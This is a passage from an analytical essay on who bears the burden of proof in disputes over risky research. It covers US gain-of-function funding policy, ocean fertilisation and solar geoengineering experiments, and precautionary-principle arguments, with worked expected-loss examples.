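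NIH suspended 40 projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new rules. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Some of the others studied antibodies and weren't directly connected to altering a pathogen. If those descriptions are right, the suspension covered much more than the experiments whose risk Lipsitch and Inglesby had calculated.

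The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but the replacement did not appear until 20 July 2026. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To count as dangerous, a project must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, weakening the protection a vaccine gives, or recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

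The 2017 framework allowed a scientist to argue that a dangerous experiment was worth the risk. The new policy requires the scientist to show that the experiment is not dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be, the scientist and the institution must submit an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for preventing the forbidden outcomes. A new independent board then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no concern. A laboratory can lose its federal funding for up to five years over a false declaration.

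The policy is less clear about how likely an outcome must be to count. It excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely and includes those with a "non-trivial likelihood", without giving a number. If "highly unlikely" means a chance of 1 in 1,000, the policy could allow an experiment with an expected toll of thousands of deaths. A footnote adds that the possible benefit of a medical treatment "should be weighed" against the harm. That seems to bring benefits back into the definition, although the policy says elsewhere that the benefits of such research do not outweigh its risks. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that in practice the policy might prove either too permissive or too strict.

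Others objected to the ban itself. The American Society for Microbiology said that the ban's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens*, reports similar warnings from infectious disease specialists. Scientists for Science made the same arguments in 2014, and the policy includes no new estimate of the risk in response.

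Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed no guidance from NIH and described the identified projects as paused. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* ties the end of the pause to that guidance. Some of the projects have therefore been paused for about a year and a half, pending rules that will determine whether they count as dangerous.

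### A burden that keeps moving

| Period | Default | What had to be shown | Who judged | Projects reviewed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Publish | By objectors: that publication was too dangerous | Biosecurity board, as adviser, and the journals | 2 papers delayed |
| 2012–13 | Wait | No formal test | The researchers | No official count |
| 2014–17 | Wait | By the government: an assessment and a new policy | The government, with outside advice | 21 stopped, 10 of them later exempted |
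| 2017–25 | Proceed after review | By proponents: benefits that justify the risk, and no safer method | Departmental committee | 3 reviewed in the first five years |
| May 2024 policy | Proceed after review | Much the same, for more kinds of research | Institution, then department | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
| From May 2025 | Wait | Nothing a researcher could show | White House and NIH | 40 suspended |
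| July 2026 policy | No funding | By proponents: that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research | New independent board | The 40 still suspended in late November |

The default changed repeatedly in fifteen years, mostly for reasons other than better estimates of the probability. Laboratory accidents preceded the 2014 pause, and a pandemic of disputed origin preceded the 2025 order. Either could be a good reason to reassess a risk. But nobody has reconciled the two calculations in *mBio*, and a 2023 editorial, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, says the controversy "was never resolved".

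Changes of president do not fully explain the policy shifts either. Trump's first administration lifted the funding pause in 2017, and his second imposed the suspension in 2025. The Obama and Biden administrations both limited the research. Under every version of the policy since 2014, the most dangerous experiments should not go ahead merely because no objector has proved harm. That principle looks fairly settled, as does the narrower duty of scientists to identify such work and assess its risks before they receive public money, which is a burden of production.

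The burden of persuasion is much less settled. Between 2017 and 2025 a scientist could meet it with evidence of unique benefits, but since July 2026 that evidence may not count. None of the policies has stated a maximum acceptable probability, so a new administration can change the standard without disputing anyone's risk estimates. So a laboratory can't plan ten years of work around rules that may last three, and people who fear an escaped virus can't rely on a ban that another president could withdraw.

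A law would be harder to reverse. According to the 2026 policy, Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research by American organisations, because the present ban works through federal funding. A private company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, much as companies were under the NIH guidelines of 1976, although a virus it made would be just as dangerous.

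## Geoengineering experiments: when not acting is also dangerous

Geoengineering is meant to reduce a danger that keeps growing while people decide whether to act, whereas stopping a virus experiment leaves the world with the same risk of natural pandemics as before. *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from the French think tank Ifri, cites a United Nations forecast that global warming could peak at between 2.2 °C and 3.6 °C this century. Proponents and objectors can therefore each call the other side's preferred course reckless.

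Most of the disputes have concerned two techniques. One is ocean fertilisation, which feeds plankton so that they absorb carbon. In some seas, especially around Antarctica, plankton have plenty of most nutrients but too little iron. Adding iron sets off a bloom, which takes carbon dioxide out of the surface water, and the water then absorbs more from the air. The carbon can stay in the deep ocean for centuries if enough dead plankton sink there, but most of it soon returns to the air if animals and bacteria eat them near the surface.

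Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or mineral particles about 20 kilometres up. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth by roughly half a degree. The effect faded over the next couple of years as the particles fell out, so anyone who wanted lasting cooling would have to keep replacing them.

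### The London rule for ocean fertilisation

The London Convention of 1972 and its stricter successor, the London Protocol of 1996, govern the dumping of waste at sea. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to fertilise part of the Pacific with iron and sell carbon credits. The treaties' members responded that, given what was known, large-scale operations "were currently not justified", according to *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, a history by the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties. In 2008 they resolved that countries should not allow any ocean fertilisation except legitimate scientific research. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that research meeting certain conditions may fall outside the legal definition of dumping, while full-scale use counts as dumping and should not go ahead.

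The London Convention and London Protocol's *Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010) sets out what a proponent must show for an experiment to count as legitimate research. At the first stage, the proposal must address a scientific question and explain why other methods could not reasonably answer it. Economic interests must not influence the work, and nobody may profit directly from the experiment. Other scientists must review the proposal, and the proponents must promise to publish their results.

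A proposal that passes goes on to an environmental assessment, in which the proponent has to predict where the added material will go and what it will do. Decaying plankton can use up the oxygen in deep water. Blooms can produce toxins or greenhouse gases such as methane and nitrous oxide, and use up nutrients that would have fed plankton elsewhere. The proponent also has to identify gaps in the evidence, plan how to monitor the effects, and say what will happen if the predictions are wrong. Consent "should be sought" from every country in the region that might be affected, although the framework does not make a refusal final.

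Officials should reject the proposal or ask for changes if "the risks and/or uncertainties" are unacceptably high, so uncertainty alone can defeat a proposal. The members made this more explicit in an amendment, London Protocol (2013). Under the amendment, officials must not consider an activity further if there is too little information to determine its likely effects, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent.

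The proponent of an ocean fertilisation experiment has to predict only the effects of the experiment itself, which may cover a few hundred square kilometres for a few weeks. The effects of fertilising a whole ocean can remain unknown, so the requirement still allows experiments meant to find out what nobody knows.

The standard of proof is much vaguer. The 2010 framework includes a sample grid that rates risks by their probability and consequences. It rates a mild consequence with a low probability as "low", but a severe consequence with a negligible probability as "High/Medium/Low". That covers every possible rating, so the grid doesn't help officials assess improbable catastrophes.

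### LOHAFEX and Haida Gwaii

The first hard case for the 2008 resolution came three months later, in January 2009, when the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town for LOHAFEX, an Indian-German experiment to spread up to 20 tonnes of iron sulphate over about 300 square kilometres of the South Atlantic. Campaigners said the experiment broke a decision that members of the Convention on Biological Diversity had made in Bonn the previous May. That decision asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small studies in coastal waters. An expert group at UNESCO's oceanographic commission had already called the coastal limit arbitrary, because the main scientific questions arise in the open ocean.

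Germany's environment ministry wanted the experiment stopped. The research ministry suspended it while the ship was at sea, commissioned independent reviews, and let it proceed about two weeks later.

LOHAFEX would probably have passed most of the 2010 test. Public institutes ran it, nobody stood to profit, and its question, whether a bloom carries carbon into the deep sea, was hard to answer in a tank. Nobody had detected lasting damage from about a dozen earlier iron experiments. Its procedure was weaker, because the independent reviews came after the ship had left port. Plankton grew, but the water lacked the silica that diatoms, an important group of plankton, need for their shells. Small animals ate much of the bloom, and very little extra carbon sank. These results gave people a reason to lose interest in the technique, rather than creating the momentum for deployment that objectors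 often fear from research.

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off Canada. The village of Old Massett had paid for most of the project, and Russ George, who had run Planktos, helped lead it. They hoped that the iron would increase plankton and therefore salmon, and that they could sell carbon credits. The public learned of the project only in October.

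The iron release would have failed the first stage of the 2010 test. The company planned to profit directly, and it had neither submitted the work for the required review nor obtained a permit. Supporters credited the iron with the large salmon catches that followed, but salmon numbers vary too much from year to year for a single trial to show this. No one demonstrated serious harm either. The framework's main weakness was that the company could bypass it. Canadian officers searched the company's offices the following year, long after the bloom had gone.

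### An amendment that is not in force

The 2008 and 2010 resolutions are not legally binding. The 2013 amendment would be, but only for members that accept it, and only once two-thirds of the Protocol's members have done so. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists nine acceptances as of 2025, from Australia and eight European countries. The Protocol has more than 50 members, so this is about a quarter of the number required. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* reports that officials at that meeting reminded countries to accept the amendment. The members also drew up a work plan to increase ratifications, according to IMO's text of their statement. The two resolutions continue to apply until the amendment takes effect.

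The amendment restricts only the marine geoengineering activities on a list, and ocean fertilisation is the only one there. The IMO page wrongly describes it as banning all marine geoengineering except the listed activities. Anyone who wants the amendment to restrict another technique must persuade the members to add it to the list. Other parts of the Protocol may still apply to unlisted techniques, since adding material to the sea can count as dumping.

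In 2023 the members tried to cover part of this gap with a statement on four more techniques, including making the sea more alkaline and brightening the clouds over it. They said all four could cause widespread, lasting or severe harm, and made another request, that everything except legitimate research "should be deferred" (IMO's *LC 45 LP 18*). Two years later they noted that a growing number of activities were under way, some run by private companies.

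### The biodiversity decision

In October 2010, two weeks after the London framework, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity extended their own ocean rule to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. Their decision, X/33, invites governments to ensure that no such activity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks, including social and cultural ones, have been properly considered. It exempts small-scale studies in a controlled setting that need to gather specific data and have been thoroughly assessed beforehand.

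The default is therefore to wait, and proponents bear the burden of proof. But the decision does not specify how strong the scientific basis must be or who judges whether it is adequate. The restriction also applies in the absence of "science based, global, transparent and effective control", so better science would not be enough without an institution to oversee the work. *LC/LP Agrees on Ocean Fertilization Assessment Framework* (2010), a comment written that month, said that the London framework appeared to provide what the biodiversity convention called for in ocean research. No comparable framework exists for the stratosphere.

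Campaigners call X/33 a moratorium. In a November 2026 briefing for the UN climate conference, HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition opposed to geoengineering, asked governments to uphold the "repeatedly reaffirmed de facto moratorium". "Repeatedly reaffirmed" is accurate, since a 2024 decision, reproduced by the campaign organisation ETC Group (2024), reaffirmed the earlier ones and urged countries to implement them. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, more cautiously describes X/33 as a precautionary approach that discourages large-scale geoengineering. X/33 is an invitation, so it cannot bind anyone, and the United States has never joined the convention. In 2016 the members also noted that more research was needed to understand the effects, which is hard to reconcile with reading X/33 as a ban on research.

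### SPICE, SCoPEx and Alameda

Between 2012 and 2024, opposition ended three well-known experiments related to reflecting sunlight. None could have changed the climate.

| Experiment | Planned release | Who stopped it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, England | About 150 litres of water from a hose one kilometre up | The project's leader, in May 2012 | No rules for such research, and a patent application |
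| SCoPEx, planned for Sweden | Up to 2 kg of chalk dust at 20 km, after an equipment test with no release | The Swedish Space Corporation in 2021, then Harvard in 2024 | No consultation with the Saami, and fears about eventual use |
| Cloud brightening, Alameda, California | Sea-salt spray from the deck of a museum ship | The city council, in June 2024 | Late notice to the city, and doubts about the purpose |

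SPICE was a British project on how to deliver particles to the stratosphere. Its outdoor test would have sent water up a hose to a tethered balloon above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The research council funding it asked an expert panel to apply five criteria before the test could go ahead. Two concerned safety and compliance with regulations, and the panel was satisfied on both. The other three required the team to communicate its purpose clearly, consider how others might eventually use the technology, and find ways to learn what the public thought. The panel wanted more work on these, and the council postponed the test. Matthew Watson, the project's leader, cancelled it in May 2012, citing the lack of agreed rules and a patent application by two people connected with the project.

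SCoPEx would have released two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon so that Harvard scientists could measure how the particles behaved. That is about a seven-billionth of the mass of sulphur dioxide from Pinatubo. A test of the balloon and its instruments, which would have released no particles, was due in northern Sweden in June 2021. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to object. They warned of the catastrophic effects of suddenly stopping large-scale injections, and said that the technology could weaken efforts to cut emissions. Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having launched the balloon.

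The Alameda experiment did begin, in April 2024, when scientists from the University of Washington sprayed tiny salt particles from the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier, to study how the spray travelled. Similar particles might one day brighten clouds over the sea. The city halted the work within weeks, partly because officials had not known about it in advance. The city's consultants then found no measurable health risk to people nearby, but the council voted unanimously in June to end the experiment.

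### From safety to consent and future use

In all three cases the proponents had met, or could easily have met, any ordinary burden of proof about physical danger, but that didn't save the experiments. The objectors were asking instead who had agreed to the experiments and what they would lead to.

The objectors had a good case on consent. An experiment on a technology meant to alter everyone's climate affects more people than those who might breathe the spray, and under the London framework of 2010, proponents were already expected to consult widely and seek consent. Harvard and the University of Washington could easily have consulted people earlier. But neither Sweden nor California had a rule about whose agreement was needed. A proponent can meet a requirement to ask the city council or the Saami Council, but not one to obtain the agreement of everyone a future programme might affect.

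The question about future use is harder to fit into the opening section's formula, under which restriction is better when p exceeds C / H. Two kilograms of chalk had almost no chance of injuring anyone. The relevant p is the chance that the experiment leads to a large programme that would not otherwise have happened and that turns out badly. Suppose that a disastrous programme would cost $100 trillion and that cancelling the experiment would waste $20 million. Restriction is then better if p exceeds 1 in 5 million. Both dollar figures are invented, but they show why someone can object to the experiment without believing that the balloon itself is dangerous.

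Still, unless someone can estimate p, this argument also counts against almost any climate model that simulates stratospheric aerosols, and against a report of fewer side effects than expected, because either could make aerosol use slightly more likely. Research can also lower the chance of a bad programme, as LOHAFEX did for iron fertilisation. Neither the proponents nor the objectors could show which effect would be larger, so the outcome depended on who bore the burden of proof. In Norfolk, Sweden and Alameda the proponents bore it, although no rule had assigned it to them beforehand.

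### The non-use agreement and the case for research

In January 2022 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed to make that default official. Under the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, governments would refuse to fund the technology, grant patents on it or deploy it. They would also ban outdoor experiments and oppose the technology in international institutions. Hundreds of researchers have signed. They argue mainly on political grounds that a programme would have to run for decades under a fair system of global control, which they do not believe is possible. They also fear that the prospect of a cheap remedy will help governments and oil companies delay cutting emissions.

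Supporters of geoengineering research published their own open letter in 2023, with signatories including the climate scientist James Hansen. They argued that governments may face pressure to use the technology as warming gets worse, and that people will decide badly if nobody has studied it. They did not call for deployment. In 2021 the US National Academies had recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years, with limits on outdoor experiments.

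Both sides could agree that nobody should deploy the technology now. They disagree about whether research makes a mistaken deployment more or less likely, and whether it weakens efforts to cut emissions. There is little evidence on whether it weakens those efforts. In a German experiment published in 2016, people who learned about stratospheric aerosols then bought more carbon offsets than people who had not learned about them. That counts against the idea that individuals do less to cut emissions when they hear of a remedy, but it is weak evidence of how a finance ministry or an oil company would behave.

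Another argument for research is that a single country or a billionaire might act alone, because the materials are cheap. The same worry appears in arguments about AI races. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. If so, the world has more time to decide, which weakens the case for urgent research and for an urgent ban equally.

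Lawyers disagree about which side precaution favours. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that researchers have concluded that international law points away from solar geoengineering. That is a natural reading of the biodiversity convention's decision X/33. But the 1992 UN climate convention also calls for precautionary measures, in its case against climate change. Its members are supposed to prevent the causes of warming and "mitigate its adverse effects", a phrase that some proponents think could cover reflecting sunlight. This second reading is weaker, because the drafters were surely thinking of other measures, but it shows that the word "precaution" cannot settle the matter by itself.

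### Public money, state bans and private firms

In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), climate scientist Jessica Wan says that geoengineering was "pretty taboo for a long time". The taboo has weakened unevenly. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including five projects that might involve outdoor experiments. Researchers planned to thicken Arctic sea ice, brighten clouds, and use a balloon to expose mineral samples to the stratosphere and bring them back. The agency required a published environmental assessment and consultation with local people before any outdoor test. These requirements are close to what the SPICE panel wanted in 2011, and they give proponents a burden of proof they can meet.

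In the United States, Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to alter the weather, temperature or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. In Florida, a violation is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Some supporters of these laws believe that aircraft trails already contain secret chemicals. The laws have no exception for the small experiments that X/33 allows, so a scientist with a few grams of chalk faces the same prohibition as a company with a fleet of aircraft, even if there is evidence that the experiment is safe.

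Stardust Solutions, a private Israeli-American company founded in 2023, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop a reflective particle and the means to spread it. It hopes to sell the system to governments and says it will not deploy without them. Its investors make money only if somebody buys the system. The London framework excludes this kind of economic interest from ocean research, but no equivalent rule covers the stratosphere. If governments adopted only the part of the non-use agreement that ends public funding, much of the remaining knowledge would belong to companies trying to sell the technology. The full agreement would avoid this because it also bans patents and outdoor experiments, but it would need many more governments to enforce it.

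In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found them deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. In 2024 Switzerland tried and failed to have the UN Environment Assembly set up an expert group on solar geoengineering, partly because African countries wanted a stronger commitment to non-use. The University of Amsterdam reports that the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya in November 2026, closed without agreeing its main decision. This failure increases the danger of doing nothing, but it also makes it harder to believe that the same governments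 could jointly run a geoengineering programme for a century.

### Risk on both sides

The worst outcomes of warming include lethal heat, failed harvests, rising seas and the possible collapse of ice sheets. Aerosol injection would reduce some of these harms, probably quickly. But it might also shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer, and it would do little about ocean acidification.

The most distinctive danger of stratospheric aerosol injection is stopping it abruptly. The particles mask warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. If a programme masking 1 °C of warming ended suddenly because of a war or a political collapse, most of the particles would be gone within a year or two, and much of the masked warming could arrive within about a decade. At the recent rate of roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, the same warming would take about 40 years, giving plants, animals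 and farmers far more time to adapt.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this "termination shock" is easier to prevent than people assume. It would happen only if the programme were large, the interruption lasted for months, and nobody else were willing to restart it. Countries that depended on the cooling could keep spare aircraft. This argument is convincing for a technical failure or an attack on one airbase, but less so for a global catastrophe that leaves many governments unable to act, which is also when a second disaster would do the most damage. The danger also grows with the amount of warming the programme masks, so a small programme would carry much less termination risk.

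### Sunstein's objection and two replies

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. If a rule forbids anything that might cause serious harm, and every option might, then it forbids every option, including doing nothing. People escape the contradiction only by ignoring some of the risks, usually the less vivid ones. In geoengineering, a rule like the Wingspread statement would forbid injecting aerosols because of termination shock, but it would also forbid the decision not to inject them because of the warming.

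People will go on burning fossil fuel while they decide about aerosols. That is an activity, so the Wingspread rule applies to it, even if a defender could argue that the rule doesn't apply to refraining from something. The distinction between acting and refraining also matters less to people facing a lethal heatwave than it does in philosophy.

The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner had a better reply to the objection that the precautionary principle forbids every option. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits the principle to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes from the other options. The possible outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes invented disasters. In these cases, decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst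 case, a rule known as maximin. The principle does not forbid everything, because some option always has the least bad worst case.

Gardiner's conditions fit emissions cuts fairly well but fit aerosols badly, because the cautious option has to guarantee a tolerable minimum, and refraining from using aerosols may not do that if emissions stay high. The rule still gives an answer, but the answer depends on whether severe warming or termination shock would be worse, which is itself disputed. Gardiner, a critic of geoengineering, objects to calling it a "lesser evil" for an emergency when the people preparing it belong to the generation that is letting the emergency happen.

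Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers another reply to Sunstein. Steel argues that a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also forbid it, and that people should choose the least costly of the consistent precautions. Suppose the version in use calls for action against any catastrophe with a scientifically plausible mechanism. Warming has such a mechanism, so the principle calls for a precaution. Large-scale aerosol injection would not be consistent, because it risks termination shock, which also has a plausible mechanism. Cutting emissions would be consistent, since it threatens no comparable catastrophe, at least if governments do it sensibly.

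Sunstein's dilemma then disappears, because cutting emissions is a third option. That reply is strong as long as the option is available. The government of a small, hot country can't make the large emitters cut their emissions, so it may be left with two options that both fail Steel's test. Steel thinks a version of the precautionary principle that leads to paralysis needs adjusting, for instance by requiring stronger evidence that a threat is real. The evidence that warming causes harm is much stronger than the evidence that an aerosol program would end abruptly, so a demanding enough version could recommend the aerosols. How much evidence to require is again a question about the standard of proof.

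### How the default decides

A small example with invented losses shows how much depends on the default. In it, emissions are already fixed, so the only choice is whether to inject aerosols.

| Choice | Warming turns out mild | Warming turns out severe, injections last | Warming turns out severe, injections stop abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Inject | 20 | 20 | 100 |

A rule that forbids any option with a possible loss above 50 forbids both injecting and refraining, which is Sunstein's point. Under maximin, refraining is better because its worst-case loss is 60, compared with 100 for injecting. But if spare aircraft and international agreements could reduce the loss from an abrupt stop to 50, injecting would be better under maximin.

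Now suppose that severe warming has a probability of one half, and let r be the chance that injections would stop abruptly if warming were severe. Refraining has an expected loss of 35. Injecting has an expected loss of

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (20 + 80r) = 20 + 40r,

which is lower when r is below 37.5%. A proponent who puts r at 10% expects a loss of 24 from injecting. An objector who puts it at 80% expects 52. Nobody has run such a programme, so there is no record to show which of them is right. If the default is to refrain, the proponent has to prove that r is below 37.5%, and will fail. If the default is to inject, the objector has to prove that r is above 37.5%, and will fail as well. The evidence is the same in both cases.

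Research might settle the question. If r is equally likely to be 10% or 80%, injecting without further research has an expected loss of 38, slightly worse than the 35 from refraining. A conclusive study would let governments inject if r is 10% and refrain if it is 80%, which would reduce the expected loss to 29.5. Supporters of the non-use agreement would answer that the study would make severe warming more likely, because governments would cut emissions less. In this example, they would be right to oppose the study only if it raised the probability of severe warming from 50% to more than about 69%. That is a large effect for a research programme, though perhaps not for one that convinced governments they had a cheap alternative to cutting emissions.

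In one respect, the example overstates what an experiment like SCoPEx could show. Whether injections would stop abruptly depends mostly on wars, elections and treaties, and SCoPEx's balloon, with its two kilograms of chalk, could not have measured any of those. It could have reduced the uncertainty about how particles behave in the stratosphere, and so about side effects. A study that moved r across 37.5% would have to be largely about politics, and neither X/33 nor the Florida law prevents such a study.

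## Which allocation rules held up across the cases

In most of these disputes the evidence stayed inconclusive for years, so whoever assigned the burden of proof largely decided the outcome. A good rule for assigning it should pass four tests. Proponents and objectors should both be able to tell what evidence would satisfy it. Scientists and officials should follow it in practice. It should survive new evidence and changes of government. It should also be able to stop a project that really is dangerous.

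The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that a rule worked. Suppose an unrestrained technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 100% under a perfect rule and 99.9% under a useless one, so a safe outcome raises the odds that the rule was perfect rather than useless by only about 0.1%. If the catastrophe would have killed everyone, nobody would be left to record a failure. A rule that blocked a hundred harmless experiments would also have a record free of disasters.

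There are also few cases. In *On Asilomars* (Stanford Law School, 2015), the law professor Hank Greely counted only a couple of times when scientists had called for a halt to their own research and then met to sort out the issues. He thought that was too few to say whether the method works. There are more cases now, but the people in the later ones often had Asilomar in mind, so those cases are not independent tests of the method.

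| Case | Who first bore the burden | Standard of proof | Default | Who judged | What moved the decision | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Proponents, from the 1974 letter | No figure for overall risk | Wait, then proceed under limits | Scientists, then NIH | Containment, tests on K-12, political and commercial pressure | Most work is routine |
| Mirror bacteria | Proponents | "Compelling evidence" of no unacceptable risk | Wait | Scientists and funders, then the US government | Theory about immunity and ecology | No known attempt to make one; no US federal funding |
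| Brookhaven collider | The laboratory, by choice | None stated | Proceed | A panel the laboratory chose | Theory and the Moon's survival | Ran from 2000 to 2026 |
| Large Hadron Collider | CERN, by choice | None stated | Proceed | Mostly CERN's own physicists and committees | Theory, then white dwarfs | No restriction on safety grounds |
| Collider lawsuits | Objectors | A credible threat (US) or a coherent account (Germany) | Proceed | Judges | Procedure in the US, lack of a mechanism in Germany | No court restricted the collider |
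| Gain-of-function research | Objectors, over publication in 2011 | No maximum probability | Changed repeatedly | Advisory board, then government | Accidents, a pandemic, politics | US funding ban since July 2026 |
| Ocean fertilisation | Proponents, from 2008 | Risk or uncertainty not "unacceptably high" | Wait, except for research | National authorities | Plans to sell carbon credits | Binding amendment not in force |
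| Stratospheric aerosols | Proponents, in practice | None agreed | Wait, except for small studies | Funders, universities, local bodies | Consent and fear of later use | No binding global rule; bans in some US states |

### When one side has to prove everything

Making the objector prove harm is the easiest rule to apply, but it fails the fourth test because the only conclusive proof of an unprecedented catastrophe may be the catastrophe itself. The signatories of the 1974 letter and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria would have lost under this rule. In 2014 the US government abandoned it for the most dangerous virus experiments, and no administration has restored it. The rule is reasonable for work with a long record, such as ordinary cloning in E. coli K-12, where a new hazard would probably make a laboratory worker sick long before it caused a global disaster.

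The opposite rule, that the proponent must prove safety, can stop a dangerous project. But if "safe" means zero risk, it stops every other project too, as Sydney Brenner's question at Asilomar showed. The rule also gives proponents a reason to avoid numbers. According to Johnson, the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk from the LHC at no more than 1 in 50 million. John Ellis of CERN contacted Rees and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Ellis told colleagues he was keeping the statement in case the issue came up again.

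Another physicist, Nima Arkani-Hamed, told *The New York Times* that the collider had a minuscule probability of making dragons that might eat us. He was alluding to quantum theory, which gives almost any event some tiny chance of happening. Johnson calls the remark a straw man, because the critics were worried about a specific mechanism. It is a fair reply to someone who demands zero risk, since no machine could pass that test, but not to someone who only wants evidence that p is below p*.

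A milder version of the rule governed American gain-of-function research from 2017. It required proponents to show that the benefits justified the risk and that no safer method would work. Both sides could make their case under it. It stayed in force through one change of president but not the next. Only three projects are known to have reached the committee in five years, so it is hard to tell how faithfully anyone followed the rule. The similar rule for mirror bacteria has been easy to follow so far because nobody is known to be trying to make them.

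### A mechanism first, then exclusion

Germany's constitutional court required the objector to give a coherent account of the danger before the state had to exclude it. The requirement on the objector held up well. Both sides can apply it, since it distinguishes Plaga's published calculations from the unexplained "atto-quasar". CERN followed a similar rule without a court order when it commissioned a new safety study after theorists described how a collider might make black holes.

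Physicists in California had gone through the same two stages in the 1970s, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. In 1974 Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that an abnormal, very dense form of nuclear matter might be stable. At a conference that year, someone asked what would happen if it could also grow. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory was then starting up the Bevalac, an accelerator for smashing nuclei together, and later planned to upgrade it for nuclei as heavy as uranium. In January 1978 the laboratory convened a committee, which met for a day and a half and agreed unanimously that the machine would not create such matter.

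The committee argued that the matter would have to be electrically neutral and more stable than any known nuclear matter. It also pointed out that cosmic rays had struck the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without harm. This second argument was sounder for the Bevalac than for Brookhaven's collider. The Bevalac's nuclei hit stationary targets, as cosmic rays do on the Moon, so its products would not have been unusually slow.

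The Berkeley physicists accepted that a published mechanism deserved an answer, but they gave it in private. Lee sat on the committee, as did the laboratory official who had recruited its members. The committee's conclusions filled one page, which few physicists ever saw. When the physicist Joseph Kapusta later asked for a copy, the director's office could not find one.

The second half of the German rule has the same weakness. No court has yet made a state show that a coherent danger is "practically excluded", and the judges left the government free to decide what that means, so we don't know whether the rule could stop a dangerous project. Johnson has more confidence in courts, which he considers well placed to handle uncertain risks because they weigh evidence impartially and hear complaints from the people affected. In a later article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*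 (2021), he argues that judges can check for conflicts of interest and untested assumptions without shutting down research at the frontier of science. They probably could, but the American and German courts decided the LHC cases without reaching those checks.

### Limits that loosen with evidence

The graded limits on recombinant DNA research have the best record. Scientists drafted them, and a panel of lay residents in Cambridge reviewed them and came to nearly the same conclusions. NIH's researchers generally followed them. The limits lasted through the Ford, Carter and Reagan administrations and changed as evidence about the E. coli strain K-12 came in. They also kept the experiments that looked most dangerous on hold.

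That record is less impressive than it looks, because the hazard turned out to be small. The scientists at Asilomar had intended to revise the classes upward or downward, but nearly all the important revisions went downward. Nobody knows whether NIH would have tightened the limits on a popular and increasingly profitable field if the evidence had been alarming. NIH also relaxed some limits before researchers had finished the tests proposed at Falmouth. Graded limits work only if a barrier can reduce exposure, which rules them out for organisms meant for release and, if the warnings are right, for mirror bacteria.

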